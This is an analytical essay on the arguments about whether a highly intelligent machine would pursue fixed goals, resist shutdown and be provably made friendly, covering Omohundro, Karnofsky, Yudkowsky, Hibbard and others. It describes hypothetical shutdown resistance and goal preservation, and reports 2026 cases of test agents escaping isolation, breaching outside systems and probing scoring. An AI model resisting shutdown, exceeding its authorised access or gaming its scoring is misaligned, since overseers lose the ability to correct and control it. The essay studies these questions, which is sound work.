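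## Would a highly intelligent machine pursue goals and resist being switched off?

A machine that rewrote its own code within weeks would do little harm if it only answered questions or if people could switch it off whenever they chose. The institute's warning therefore also depends on premise 3, that the machine will act to maximise a fixed goal, and premise 4, that people could not stop it.

Steve Omohundro, the institute's usual source for premise 3, was a computer scientist who had helped design programming languages. He thought the reasoning was simple. Omohundro (2016) argues in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* that a robot whose goal is to play good chess will play no chess once somebody turns it off, so it should try to stay on. He adds that his nine-year-old nephew can explain this to friends, but that people at some of his early lectures stood up, "red in the face", to dispute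 it.

### Why a chess robot would resist

Omohundro (2008) opened his paper with the same robot. He wrote that unless its designers took special precautions, it would resist being turned off, try to break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. It would do these things without being programmed to, because they would help it play chess.

Omohundro explained the steps of the argument in March 2008 at a conference on AGI in Memphis, and *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) is the transcript. He starts with a system that tries to accomplish some goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it. The argument applies whatever the goal is and however the system was built. Once the system is powerful enough, it can change its own software or hardware. A better algorithm would improve everything it did afterwards, so it has a strong reason to look for one.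 But a careless change might alter its goal, which would make everything it did afterwards worse by its present standards. It therefore has reason to study itself closely and state its goal exactly before it changes anything.

Omohundro next argues that the goal will take the form of a utility function. Suppose a man prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. If he is in Chicago, he will pay to go to New York, then to Memphis, then back to Chicago, and he will have spent three fares to end up where he started. According to a theorem in economics, an agent is open to losses like this unless it behaves as if it were maximising expected utility, which is the average score of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Competitors in business and in nature exploit only the weaknesses they come across, but Omohundro expected a self-improving machine to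 look for all its own weaknesses and remove them in advance.

On this argument, the machine will usually resist any change to its goal, like Gandhi with the pill. In *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), on his site Self-Aware Systems, Omohundro gives the example of someone who tries to make the chess robot play checkers as well. The robot would resist because it would then play less chess. It will also protect itself, because it can't play chess if it is destroyed or turned off. And since matter, energy, space and time are useful for almost any goal, it will try to get more of them, even if others already have them.

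He allows for a few exceptions. A system that had become very poor might accept payment to change its goal. Carl Shulman, who later wrote for the institute, suggested another exception, in which a machine in a conflict gives itself a desire for revenge to make its threats believable.

Suppose, for example, that the robot's score is the total number of games it will ever play, and it plays ten a day. Its owner plans to switch it off tonight, but it could otherwise run for another year and play 3,650 more games. Trying to prevent the shutdown, with only a 1% chance of success, would gain it 36.5 games on average, so the robot would try unless doing so would lose it more games than that.

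If the score counts only the current game, the robot loses nothing when its owner turns it off after that game, so the same calculation gives it no reason to resist then. This robot may be just as good at chess as the first one.

So the conclusion depends on how far into the future the machine's goal extends, whether its model of the world includes its own off switch, and whether it can do anything about the switch. The theorem doesn't establish any of these things. A robot that cares only about the present game can have consistent preferences, and nobody could trick it into paying three fares. The words "as if" also make the theorem weaker than it sounds because, as Karnofsky remarked, one can fit a utility function to any set of actions.

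*The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), a post by Responsible Intelligent Systems on a Utrecht University website, takes this objection further. A chess program searches among chess moves, and its goal has no meaning outside that search. Guarding a power supply is not a chess move, so the post concludes that the program's search could never lead it to do so, however much computing power it had. This is correct about chess programs, and Omohundro's choice of example was unfortunate. But the argument does not apply to a system whose possible moves include running commands on a computer, because the computer is then part of what it searches.

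The abstract of *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) calls the drives tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", so Omohundro himself didn't claim that they were inevitable. But he doubted that the obvious ways of counteracting them would work. If designers blocked the machine's access to its own code, or gave it an aversion to changing itself, he expected it to look for a way around the restriction, perhaps by building another program to do what it couldn't do itself.

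### Software that does only what it is told

Greg Fish, a programmer who wrote the sceptical science blog World of Weird Things, thought all this was nonsense. In January 2011 he replied to a post by Michael Anissimov of the institute that had quoted Omohundro's example of a chess robot. "That's not a chess-playing robot!" Fish wrote in *waiting for our post-singularity robot overlords*, calling it a berserker drone.

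Fish based his argument on the way software runs in layers. The robot's chess playing, and anything it learns, takes place in the application layer at the top. That layer reaches the hardware only through the operating system, which presents the robot's body to it as a set of abstractions. To prevent a shutdown, the robot would have to change settings in the BIOS, the basic software that starts the machine, and override every command to turn it off. It wouldn't know that those settings existed unless a programmer had told it where to find them. Fish therefore thought, contrary to Omohundro, that designers would need to write special instructions to make a robot resist shutdown, rather than take special precautions to make it accept one. If a robot did have such instructions, Fish would be more afraid of the programmer than of the robot.

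Fish's account is accurate for most programs that people wrote by hand in 2011, but it has two weaknesses as a general rule. The layers exist for the programmer's convenience, and although they give some protection, computer viruses routinely get through them. A machine could also keep running without changing its BIOS, by copying itself elsewhere, as Omohundro had suggested, or by persuading its owner to leave it on.

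The claim that the machine wouldn't know about its own settings has aged the worst. Developers train language models on huge amounts of text, including many computer manuals, so a model can learn what a BIOS is without anyone deciding to teach it.

Fish's other complaint was that Omohundro and Anissimov were arguing from "black boxes" that contained whatever technology the story needed, with no documentation and no engineers to question. Anissimov asked in the comments whether AI would never surpass people in a general sense, "not in a million years". Fish said that the question made little sense, since computers had always surpassed people at calculation, and that a machine able to do great damage "won't build itself". Anissimov then asked Fish to suppose that Anissimov and his friends did build a machine that could conquer everyone, and to answer yes or no whether it could exist.

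Fish wouldn't answer until he knew what the machine ran on, what its original goal was and how Anissimov had built it. Anissimov was asking whether a machine could conquer humanity, while Fish wanted to know why he should expect one to. Fish was right to refuse, because we learn nothing about the machines people are likely to build by stipulating one that can conquer humanity.

But Fish also made predictions about unspecified machines. He wrote that the best anyone could expect was a helpful supercomputer like the one in the film *Moon*, and that engineers would know what it could do because they would have built it. He had no more technical data about future AI than Anissimov had. The objection that nobody can make predictions about a black box would also rule out predicting that it will be safe.

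Fish could have examined one specification, Hutter's ideal agent AIXI, which is defined in equations. Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, reports that after some discussion with people from the institute, Hutter came to accept that AIXI would kill its users and seize control of its own reward button. This is a better example than the chess robot because anyone can check the reasoning against the mathematics. But Hutter designed AIXI to maximise a reward, so the example shows what follows if premise 3 is true and gives no reason to believe that it is.

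### Tools and agents

Karnofsky's second objection, in 2012, was that the institute had assumed the wrong kind of machine. His example was Google Maps, which scores several routes on things like distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings or take another road. Deceiving her would serve no purpose, because the program does not have the goal of getting her car anywhere.

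Karnofsky described a tool and an agent as two sets of instructions that both begin by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given the available data. A tool then reports that action to the user, with its likely effects and the main alternatives, while an agent carries it out. He thought that programmers could separate the calculation from what came after it in nearly all modern software, so they could choose which of the two to build. He expected AGI to be a tool by default, because almost every program so far had been one. He also thought a tool would be much safer, since people could look at its plans before anyone carried them out, and could use it to study how to make a safe agent.

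The institute had discussed an "oracle" that only answers questions, which sounds similar to a tool. Karnofsky complained that "oracle" always seemed to mean a confined agent whose own aims its operators had to thwart, whereas a tool would have no aims of its own.

Karnofsky had worked out the idea a year earlier in a long exchange with Jaan Tallinn, a supporter of the institute who helped program Skype (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011). There he described the machine in a few lines of code. The program turns the user's request into a scoring rule, predicts the outcome of each possible action, scores the outcomes, and reports the action with the highest score.

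Tallinn replied that anyone could turn this into an agent by adding a trivial "master" program that would repeatedly query it for the best next step and then take that step. He also thought competition would push people to do so, because a group that had to approve each of its machine's suggestions would fall behind a group whose machine acted without waiting.

Karnofsky agreed that converting the tool into something that acts would probably be easy, and that the tool itself would be dangerous, since it would help a greedy or malicious owner to get whatever he wanted. But he didn't expect sensible people to convert it, because they don't connect software to something that acts "until they are very confident in the safety of doing so". He said that connecting Google Maps to a car so that it could drive was "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person".

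Tallinn also turned the critics' favourite objection, that a forecast is less likely to be right the more claims it combines, against Karnofsky. He understood Karnofsky to be forecasting that the first AGI would be a tool, *and* that it would have no harmful side effects, *and* that nobody would use it to make an agent. Tallinn gave this less than a 10% chance because of the number of "ands" alone, and probably less than 1% once he considered the other evidence. Karnofsky answered that this wasn't exactly his position but might be close enough. Tallinn's objection was fair, although Karnofsky also expected people with specialised AI to overtake the institute's work before AGI of any kind arrived.

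Yudkowsky's 2012 reply begins with the difficulty of planning. Google Maps has a limited number of roads to consider, but a general planner can't examine every possible action. The rules of the Rubik's cube are completely known, yet mathematicians and programmers needed 15 years to prove that some positions require at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce a program that could solve any position in 20 or fewer. A machine that planned better than humanity would have to do original research and write new programs along the way, so most of what might be dangerous is contained in the short step "predict the outcome of each action".

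Yudkowsky then argues that the reporting step is no simpler. If someone asked the chess computer Deep Blue why it recommended a move, the full answer would be a tree of billions of positions. If a tool recommended a DNA sequence that would cure cancer, its users might have no way to check it. They would ask for plans they could understand, and the machine would then be choosing what to tell them based on how it would affect them. He borrows an example from a commenter, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The machine tells him that he will soon die, and the prediction comes true because he believes it.

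This doesn't fully answer Karnofsky's proposal. He explained in the comments that he wanted a fixed procedure for displaying results, with no goal behind it. Such a procedure wouldn't choose its words for their effect, but it also couldn't make an incomprehensible plan comprehensible. Users of a very capable tool would have to choose between plans they could understand, which might be no better than their own, and plans they took on trust, in which case their approval would add little safety.

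Karnofsky suggested trying this on a workable version of AIXI that printed its plan for people to inspect and revise. Yudkowsky answered that AIXI predicts only what its sensors will register, and that nobody would know what its internal workings represented. They might describe the world as atoms or as something no human had thought of. This is a serious obstacle for AIXI but less of one for language models, which can state a plan in English, though a readable plan may still leave out what matters.

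His third argument was that most software already acts without human approval. Computers reallocate memory, cars adjust their fuel mix, factory robots move parts, and trading programs buy and sell shares in microseconds. People think of software as something that offers suggestions because that is the part they see. Developers drop human approval when its benefit doesn't justify the time and money it takes.

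This was the best argument in the reply because it gave a reason to expect that people would build agents even if intelligence does not require it. Yudkowsky did not show that a highly intelligent machine must be an agent, and he allowed that a planner of Karnofsky's kind might turn out to be the right thing to build. On that reading, premise 3 is partly a forecast about companies and programmers, which makes it much easier to test than a claim about all possible minds.

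### Whether a machine needs intentions

Rodney Brooks, who had founded companies that made robots for homes and factories, argued in *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014, republished by Robohub) that people had no need to fear malevolent AI. He thought those who did had mistaken progress in one part of the field for progress towards machines with a will. Deep learning could teach a computer to pick out pictures of cats, he argued, but it did not give the computer "intent" or any overarching goals.

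Brooks's example was the Roomba, his former company's robot vacuum cleaner, which he thought might have more volition than any other robot. It comes out on schedule, finds its way around the furniture, avoids falling downstairs, and circles over a dirty patch until its sensors no longer detect grit in the airflow. Yet it can't tell a person from any other obstacle, and it has no concept of houses. Brooks thought that with spectacular luck there might be AI with "the intentionality of a lizard" within thirty years. A machine that could deliberately and successfully harm people would need to understand the world directly, understand people well enough to outwit them, and have dexterous hands or other tools, which he expected to take centuries.

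The philosopher John Searle denied that any of this could happen. Reviewing Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in the *New York Review of Books*, he wrote that such computers would have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency" (quoted in Hibbard, 2014, *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can’t Know"*). Searle held that a malicious machine is a danger only if its malice is real, that real malice requires consciousness, and that computers are not conscious. In his view, Deep Blue didn't really play chess, because it wasn't aware of playing.

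MIRI's January 2015 reply to both men, *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines*, argues that the danger comes from skill at planning, which a machine can have without hating anybody. A person trapped on a giant chessboard with a robotic knight controlled by Deep Blue would care where the knight was heading, whether or not Deep Blue met Searle's definition of a chess player. Faulty trading software at the firm Knight Capital did harm without malice in 2012, when it made millions of automatic trades in 45 minutes and lost about $440 million.

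MIRI also quoted the computer scientist Stuart Russell on why an indifferent planner might do harm. If a system maximises a quantity that depends on only some of the things it controls, it will often push the others to extremes. Suppose a manager's program divides 100 hours of labour between production and safety checks, and its score counts only production. The best score comes from 100 hours of production and no safety checks. The program has nothing against safety. (The word "often" is necessary. If safety checks took up no labour, the program would have no reason to cut them.)

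This is a good answer to Searle, because people injured by a machine are harmed just as much whether or not it is conscious. The same answer also addresses the part of Brooks's article about malevolence.

MIRI's argument is a weaker answer to Brooks's remark about overarching goals. In its scenario, a planner keeps "outputting" the actions it ranks highest, until it treats people as resources or as competition. This requires somebody to have given the planner the whole world to plan over and the means to carry out its plans. MIRI said there would be economic incentives to build such planners. That may well be true, but it is the same forecast about what people will build that Yudkowsky had made in reply to Karnofsky, and Brooks could fairly say that deep learning in 2014 hadn't produced a planner like this.

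Brooks's comparison with a lizard is harder to use as a test. AI agents can already carry out long tasks on a computer, such as finding and fixing a fault in a program, which no lizard could do. Someone who agrees with Brooks can say that these agents don't really intend to fix the fault. But then asking whether a machine has intentions no longer helps us predict what it will do, which was the reason for asking.

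### Whether intelligence brings power

A machine might act on a goal and still lose. In the post that provoked Fish, Anissimov called intelligence "the most powerful force in the universe that we know of". As evidence, he said that humans were more intelligent than the other hominids and eliminated them on the way to becoming the dominant species.

Fish corrected the history, pointing out that modern humans mostly outcompeted the Neanderthals and interbred with them. Neanderthals were clever hunters who used tools and seem to have had rituals. Fish thought our ancestors' advantages were creativity, curiosity and a more varied diet. He didn't believe that intelligence comes in levels that decided which group survived.

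The correction weakens Anissimov's argument more than his conclusion. If Neanderthals were nearly as clever as our ancestors, their disappearance is poor evidence that superior intelligence wins. But losing food and territory to a more effective rival, even without a massacre, is close to what the institute feared. People also couldn't interbreed with software, as Neanderthals did with our ancestors.

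Karnofsky drew an opposing comparison with mosquitoes. People are far more intelligent than mosquitoes, place no value on their welfare, and would like to be rid of them in many places, but haven't managed it. He thought people might well prefer an honest bargain with mosquitoes, if one were possible, to the present situation, and that an AI might similarly choose to negotiate with us.

Mosquitoes, however, survive because they are tiny, breed in any puddle and can replace huge losses within weeks. People are large, take many years to grow up, and depend on farms, power stations and water supplies. We are more like the large animals that humans drove to extinction. The comparison still shows that a gap in intelligence, however wide, doesn't by itself produce control. The stronger party also needs a method that works and a reason to commit the resources it requires.

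The suggestion about bargaining is stronger, and Shulman (2010) had already explored it for the institute in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*. Shulman argued that the drives are less threatening in an AI that might defeat humanity but can't be confident of doing so, because it would be less likely to win and so would have less motive to fight.

For example, suppose that victory is worth 100 to the machine, defeat is worth 0, and peaceful cooperation is worth 40. The expected value of fighting is 100 times the chance of winning, so the machine does better to fight only if that chance is above 40%. If people offer terms worth 90, the threshold rises to 90%. Premise 4 therefore depends partly on incentives, which people can influence while they still have something to offer. This protection weakens if the machine keeps getting stronger, because its chance of victory may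 eventually exceed the threshold set by the best terms people can offer.

Several critics doubted that a machine without a body could do much. One of Fish's commenters argued that even if a computer took only five seconds to think of a plan to wipe us out, it would need years to gather the resources to carry it out. Karnofsky told Tallinn that a program that could only send data over the internet might accomplish less than a healthy person with plenty of money. Yet he thought it "probably, though not definitely" correct that a sufficiently intelligent machine would find a way to overpower people, as people had found ways to kill elephants.

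Among people, intelligence isn't the same as power, which also depends on money, allies, legal authority and access to equipment. A machine starts with none of these except what people give it. Knight Capital's software could lose $440 million without a physical body because the firm had connected it to the stock market. How much a machine can do with its intelligence will depend heavily, at least in the beginning, on what its owners connect it to.

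### What agents did in 2026

AI companies now sell agents as well as tools. Such an agent is usually a language model inside a loop. The model proposes a step, a program carries it out and returns the result, and the model proposes the next step. This closely resembles Tallinn's master program. The same model can also just answer questions in a chat window. Karnofsky was therefore right that developers can separate the calculation from the action, but he was wrong about which version they would choose. Companies have even put driverless taxis on the road, which he thought no reasonable person would be tempted to do.

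During 2026 several of these companies disclosed that their agents had taken actions no one had authorised. In the best-documented case, in July, OpenAI was testing agents' computer security skills when some of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

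Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three real organisations during security tests that its staff had set up wrongly. In September OpenAI said that an agent in training had got round the limits on its internet access. OpenAI stopped that training run and paused most other work in which its most capable models used tools. The *Wall Street Journal* then reported that the company had shelved a new model that didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope.

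These cases are strong evidence against Fish's main claim. The agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone writing special instructions for it, even though OpenAI had tried to keep them isolated. The software still did only what its layers permitted, in the literal sense that something let the agents through. But Fish meant that engineers would know in advance what a machine could do, and OpenAI's engineers didn't. It took an investigation afterwards to establish what had happened and why.

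They also count against Karnofsky's expectation that people wouldn't let software act until they were very confident that it was safe. Either the developers went ahead without that confidence or they had it and were mistaken. In his defence, these agents were being tested and trained, which is when a cautious developer would hope to find such faults, and OpenAI held back work and a product as a result. Karnofsky had argued for learning from experiments, but he had not expected the experiments to reach other people's computers.

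The security test results need careful interpretation. A model in such a test is supposed to break into systems, so an attack on the wrong target may reflect unclear limits on what it could attack more than any determination to escape. This applies especially to the Anthropic cases, where the company had misconfigured the tests.

The evidence for premise 4 is mixed. People did regain control each time. But the attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI didn't find out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. The agents didn't have to defeat the off switch before then, because the people in charge of it didn't know they had a reason to use it. More capable agents could do more in that time, so premise 4 has some support even if people could eventually stop any machine.

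None of this shows a machine maximising a fixed goal. METR judged that the agents' main motive for the attack was to understand how the test's scoring worked. They sought access they hadn't been given because it would help with something they were doing, which fits one part of Omohundro's argument. But this doesn't show them protecting a permanent aim from change or gathering resources for later. Around 500 of the 1,200 agents didn't take part, which is a little surprising if all of them were pursuing one goal with the same information.

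A simpler explanation is that developers reward models during training for high scores on tasks, so the models may learn to treat anything that stands between them and a high score as an obstacle, including the rules. Omohundro described a similar problem in 2008, using the example of a chess robot whose goal was to increase the number in its record of wins. The robot could change the number without playing chess. He thought designers could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of what they wanted to happen in the world. Nobody knows how to do that reliably with a language model, whose developers shape its behaviour through training rather than writing its goal down as a formula.

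The two explanations imply different behaviour. If agents have only learned to seek high scores, their rule-breaking should mostly stop when the task ends or nobody is scoring it, and it should change when developers change the training. An agent with a fixed goal of Omohundro's kind would give up points on today's task for resources it could use later, pursue the same goal across unrelated tasks, and try to stop its developers from retraining it.

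## Can friendliness be defined and proved before such a machine exists?

Developers today give a language model its aims by training it, and find out afterwards what it has learned. The Singularity Institute wanted researchers to decide exactly what a machine should pursue, and find strong reasons to believe it would keep pursuing that goal, before anyone built one. The reason was premise 5, that nearly all goals are disastrous unless the designers choose them with great care. Premise 6 was that researchers could succeed.

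### Hibbard's critique

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, agreed with the institute that superintelligent machines were coming and could be dangerous, and he had proposed his own way of making them safe in a book. In May 2003 he reviewed the institute's guidelines and the longer text behind them, *Creating Friendly AI*. Hibbard complained in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003) that the guidelines described how an AI should revise its own highest goals but used words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" without a rigorous standard for any of them. An AI needs some test for mistakes to correct a mistaken goal, and Hibbard couldn't find one in the longer text either.

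Friendliness had a definition, but only a superintelligence could apply it. The AI would have to know most people well enough to separate each mind into layers, leave out the layer unique to that person, and converge on a form of altruism based on the rest. It could do this only after a great deal of learning, and the text left it to the programmers to supply the values that would guide that learning.

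Yudkowsky replied the next day in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (2003). He conceded most of this and called *Creating Friendly AI* "confessedly incomplete". He wrote that a finished theory would describe everything in terms of things that physically exist, information that reaches the AI's senses, and computations the AI knows how to perform. He found it alarming that he didn't have one yet. He also agreed that the theory would be unfinished until it specified how to teach the AI, and said that a young Friendly AI shouldn't be acting in the world at all. His answer was honest and set a clear standard for success, which nobody has met.

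The two men agreed less about intelligence. The institute modeled it as Bayesian reasoning, in which a system adjusts its probabilities as evidence comes in. Hibbard thought intelligence also required sensory experience and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards which actions to repeat. Yudkowsky compared non-Bayesian reasoning to a perpetual motion machine. Hibbard (2003) answered that he had called the model insufficient, not wrong. He was right about the engineering, since a theory of ideal reasoning doesn't explain how to build a reasoner, and developers of today's models use reinforcement learning. But this barely weakens premise 5, because a machine can have a bad goal however it learns.

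Hibbard's first complaint was political. He predicted that the organisations paying for AI would set its goals, which would be profit for companies and power for governments. He expected the strongest AIs to run on five-billion-dollar computers, not on researchers' desktops, and the dangerous ones to form close personal relationships with huge numbers of people. He wanted a public movement to demand regulation, with an agency to monitor AI projects.

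Yudkowsky answered that there was "nothing to fight over". He argued that anyone who knew how to give an AI a chosen set of values could give it a fair set, and he found it hard to believe that someone who understood the problem so deeply would use that knowledge for something "so small and mean". People without that understanding would lose control of the machine and die with everyone else, so he described a fight among them over its values as a fight over "who gets to commit suicide".

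This answer depends on a hard takeoff, as Yudkowsky more or less said himself. He wrote that programs with large social effects but no ability to rapidly improve themselves were "not the kind of AI I worry about", and he was willing to leave them to ordinary politics. Hibbard (2003) quoted a message in which Goertzel also thought the main division was over whether to expect a hard takeoff. So far there has been no hard takeoff, and Hibbard's forecast has held up well. Companies decide how their models should behave and train them on computers that cost billions, and hundreds of millions of people chat with them. Yudkowsky's trust in the character of talented programmers also seems at odds with the institute's argument that great intelligence doesn't bring good aims in machines.

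He had a challenge for anyone who wanted regulation, which was to name one specific rule, in enough detail to enforce, that would improve the odds. Hibbard (2003) replied that his case rested on how likely unsafe AI would be without regulation, but he later drafted a rule when the institute asked for one. The challenge was fair. Yudkowsky's view of lawmakers was harsher, and Yudkowsky (2003) wrote that democracy had "known bugs" and that Congress couldn't understand how little it knew. (MIRI now asks governments for an international halt, which is a good deal more than Hibbard wanted.)

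### Coherent extrapolated volition

A year later, the institute had a new aim for Friendly AI. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that the AI should work out what humanity would want if it knew more and thought better, and act on that, instead of following a list of values that someone had written.

Yudkowsky explains "volition" with an example of two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A because he guesses it is there, but it is in box B. Someone who knows this and gives him box A has done what he said without helping him, because Fred would have asked for box B if he had known where the diamond was.

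The proposal extends this from facts to thinking and character. Suppose Fred says he wants to kill Steve because Steve hurts people, but his real reason is hatred, which Fred himself believes never justifies killing. Yudkowsky would leave the murder out of Fred's volition, because Fred would be horrified by it if he were more like the person he wishes to be. The AI should also consider how people would develop together, since nobody's values grow in isolation.

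Extrapolation can go wrong, so the AI has to keep track of how far to trust it. Yudkowsky uses "spread" for unpredictability in what a person would come to want. "Muddle" is self-contradiction, as when someone would refuse a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't. "Distance" measures how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as he is now. The AI then looks for wishes that many people would share, weighing their strength and clarity as well as their number, so a strong, clear wish of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one of 60%.

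The AI should also need much less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about. Yudkowsky imagines an 80% chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. The AI shouldn't fill people's lives with cheesecake on that basis, but it probably should stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. If humanity's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, a young AI should call a programmer or shut itself down rather than guess.

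Goertzel, in his essay on the IEET site, called all this "very science-fictional" and "incredibly infeasible", though a great idea for a story. His criticism is fair as to feasibility, because the AI would need detailed models of billions of people and of hypothetical, wiser versions of them who had spent years growing up together. Yudkowsky didn't claim to know how to do it. He wrote that at the crucial step the AI does "something complicated", and he thought that writing this step as an ordinary program would be far beyond hopeless. He expected programmers to teach the task to an AI that was already generally intelligent, but that raises Hibbard's question again of what guides the AI until it is intelligent enough to learn.

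Goertzel had suggested an alternative, "coherent aggregated volition", which he thought might be more realistic. He admitted that it had no guarantees and that he hadn't formalised it neatly.

Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, used the proposal's earlier name. He thought the proposal was an improvement because it no longer relied on undefined words, but he doubted that humanity's wishes would converge. The AI would be predicting a range of possible futures, and there might be no single set of wishes that fitted them all. In that case the safeguard would keep the AI from acting, but that would not stop a rival from building a superintelligence by other means. Since the institute also advised people to stay out of politics, Hibbard concluded that its theory would have no real effect on the future.

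It is also hard to say whose wishes the AI would serve. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a LessWrong post, contrasts a hunter-gatherer, who wants to hunt well and become chief, with a computer scientist who is curious about a mathematical game. Enough education might turn such a hunter-gatherer into someone like the computer scientist, and the AI would then pursue goals the hunter-gatherer never had. Yudkowsky had already raised this problem, asking whether a hunter-gatherer named Fred would recognise any of the people he might become.

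Later statements of the idea are more guarded. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* presents it as something to do with an extremely advanced AGI if its makers are already extremely confident that they can give it complicated goals. The idea therefore addresses which goals to give an AGI once people know how to do so, but Premise 6 also requires knowing how.

### What a proof would cover

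The institute was interested in proof because of recursive self-improvement. Suppose an AI has a 1% chance of corrupting its goal each time it rewrites itself. After 100 rewrites the goal has about a 37% chance of being intact, and after 500 the chance is under 1%. Better testing lowers the risk at each step, but the risks still add up. In a 2005 message reprinted in MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013), Yudkowsky explained that if the axioms are consistent, a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as a proof of ten, because each step doesn't add a separate chance of failure.

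Goertzel doubted that anyone could prove a real machine friendly. He argued that a proof applies to a mathematical computer, which doesn't exist. Real computers obey the laws of physics, which physicists revise from time to time. Nor could a proof rule out aliens who are waiting for us to reach an IQ of 333 before they swoop down and eat us. Both examples are far-fetched, the second deliberately, but the same problem occurs in everyday computing. A proof about an encryption method doesn't cover the electricity a computer uses while running it, and attackers have sometimes broken encryption by measuring that electricity use.

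He also pointed out that a theorem of the form "this system will achieve goal G" is useful only if someone can write down G. People mostly grasp human values through practice and empathy rather than definitions. He would therefore teach values to an AI by interacting with it, which offers no guarantee.

His last objection was that a machine with limited computing power probably has to be somewhat unpredictable to be very intelligent. He presented this as a suspicion based on neuroscience and his own design work. He had sketched a design, GOLEM, that might be provably safe but would use far too much computing power to be practical. Language models fit his suspicion, since their developers can't predict what they will do by examining their internals. But unpredictable behaviour can still have provable limits. Nobody can foresee all the moves of a good chess program, yet its programmers can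 prove that it never makes an illegal one. A similar proof of friendliness would need rules as exact as those of chess, and nobody has them.

Both sides have also appealed to the work of the logician Kurt Gödel, with little success. Hibbard cited the incompleteness theorem, which states that any consistent mathematical system powerful enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. But designers need to prove only one property of one machine, and they can choose a machine that makes this easier. Hibbard also cited Roger Penrose's argument that a machine tied to such a mathematical system must be less capable than a human. Most logicians reject this argument, partly because it assumes that humans can tell that their own reasoning is consistent.

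Omohundro drew the opposite conclusion from Gödel's completeness theorem, writing that if a system really has some safety property, there must be a formal proof of it. But the theorem guarantees a proof only of what holds in every situation that fits the axioms, and a real machine may be safe because of something the axioms leave out. If a household robot is harmless only because the knife drawer is locked, no proof will show that it is harmless until someone adds the locked drawer to the axioms.

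### Failed proofs in cryptography

Karnofsky put the risk of disaster above 90% even with a carefully checked proof. He illustrated his thinking with a comment by Wei Dai, a LessWrong contributor, who feared that researchers would prove a design safe and then find a mistake in the proof or in its definition of safety. Dai wrote that this happens often in cryptography, even after decades of practice.

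MIRI described several such cases in its 2013 article. Michael Rabin proved in 1979 that breaking his encryption system was as hard as factoring a very large number. Ron Rivest soon noticed that an attacker could break it much more easily by tricking the user into decrypting messages of the attacker's choice. Rabin's proof was sound, but his definition of an attack did not cover this one. In 2007 another group published a digital signature scheme with a four-page security proof. The proof contained an error nobody had noticed, and two years later other researchers easily broke the scheme. Even a correct proof of this sort usually relies on the unproven assumption that some mathematical problem is hard. Gwern, in *The Existential Risk of Math Errors*, argues more generally that the unreliability of proofs limits how confident anyone can be in conclusions that rest on them.

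Karnofsky thought Dai had understated the danger. Besides an error in the proof, he feared that the formula might not capture what the programmers valued, that it might capture values which were themselves catastrophic, or that the AI might have a flawed picture of the world that only became apparent after it had changed a great deal. He admitted that he had no tight argument for his figure of 90%. If the four failures are independent, each would need a probability of about 44% for the chance of at least one to reach 90%. At 10% each, that chance is 34%. This is much lower than his estimate, but his conclusion still holds, because nobody sensible would switch on a machine with a one-in-three chance of killing everyone.

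Karnofsky's objection also relies on the institute's premise 5, because a small error is catastrophic only if human value is as fragile as that premise claims. He said he was going by the institute's "own arguments" here. Someone who agrees with Goertzel that value is fairly robust should worry less about small errors in a definition of friendliness, and less about unfriendly AI in general. So the objection counts against the institute's remedy, but not against its claim that unfriendly AI is dangerous.

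MIRI largely agreed about the limits of proofs. It wrote that nobody can be certain that a formal definition of friendliness captures everything people care about, or that the reasoning is free of errors. It also wrote that friendliness looks much harder to define than security because it involves so much philosophy. In MIRI's view, proofs could only add confidence, and they might cover only the top layer of control in an AI. But MIRI also wrote, "If we don't prove it correct, it definitely won't work." It gave no argument for "definitely", and the sentence comes close to the Scary Idea that Goertzel had criticized about three years earlier.

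The article suggests that critics had misheard. MIRI's staff tried to avoid the phrase "provably Friendly", and at first MIRI couldn't find Yudkowsky using it. A year later a reader sent in several passages that might explain the confusion, including one from 2008 in which he wrote of a "provably correct Friendly AI".

### Learning from early systems

Karnofsky's underlying objection was that complex plans usually fail when people can't test and adjust them. Goertzel had proposed a plan that included testing, in which researchers would build early AGI systems, such as artificial toddlers, scientists' helpers, game characters and robot butlers, and study their ethics along with their thinking. The researchers would develop a theory from these experiments. Humanity would then decide together whether to go on to superhuman AI, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to watch over the world and restrain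 dangerous technology.

In October 2013 Yudkowsky explained why he didn't trust this sort of evidence. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014) is a transcript of his and Muehlhauser's discussion with Karnofsky, the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, and Dario Amodei, a biophysicist who later co-founded Anthropic. Yudkowsky said that if he draws 1,000 times from a barrel without a failure, and the draws are independent and alike, he trusts the next draw to have less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing. But he argued that the first superintelligence wouldn't be another draw from the same barrel, because it would have options that none of the tested systems had and could change its own code. He didn't believe statistical testing could give anyone even 90% confidence in such a machine.

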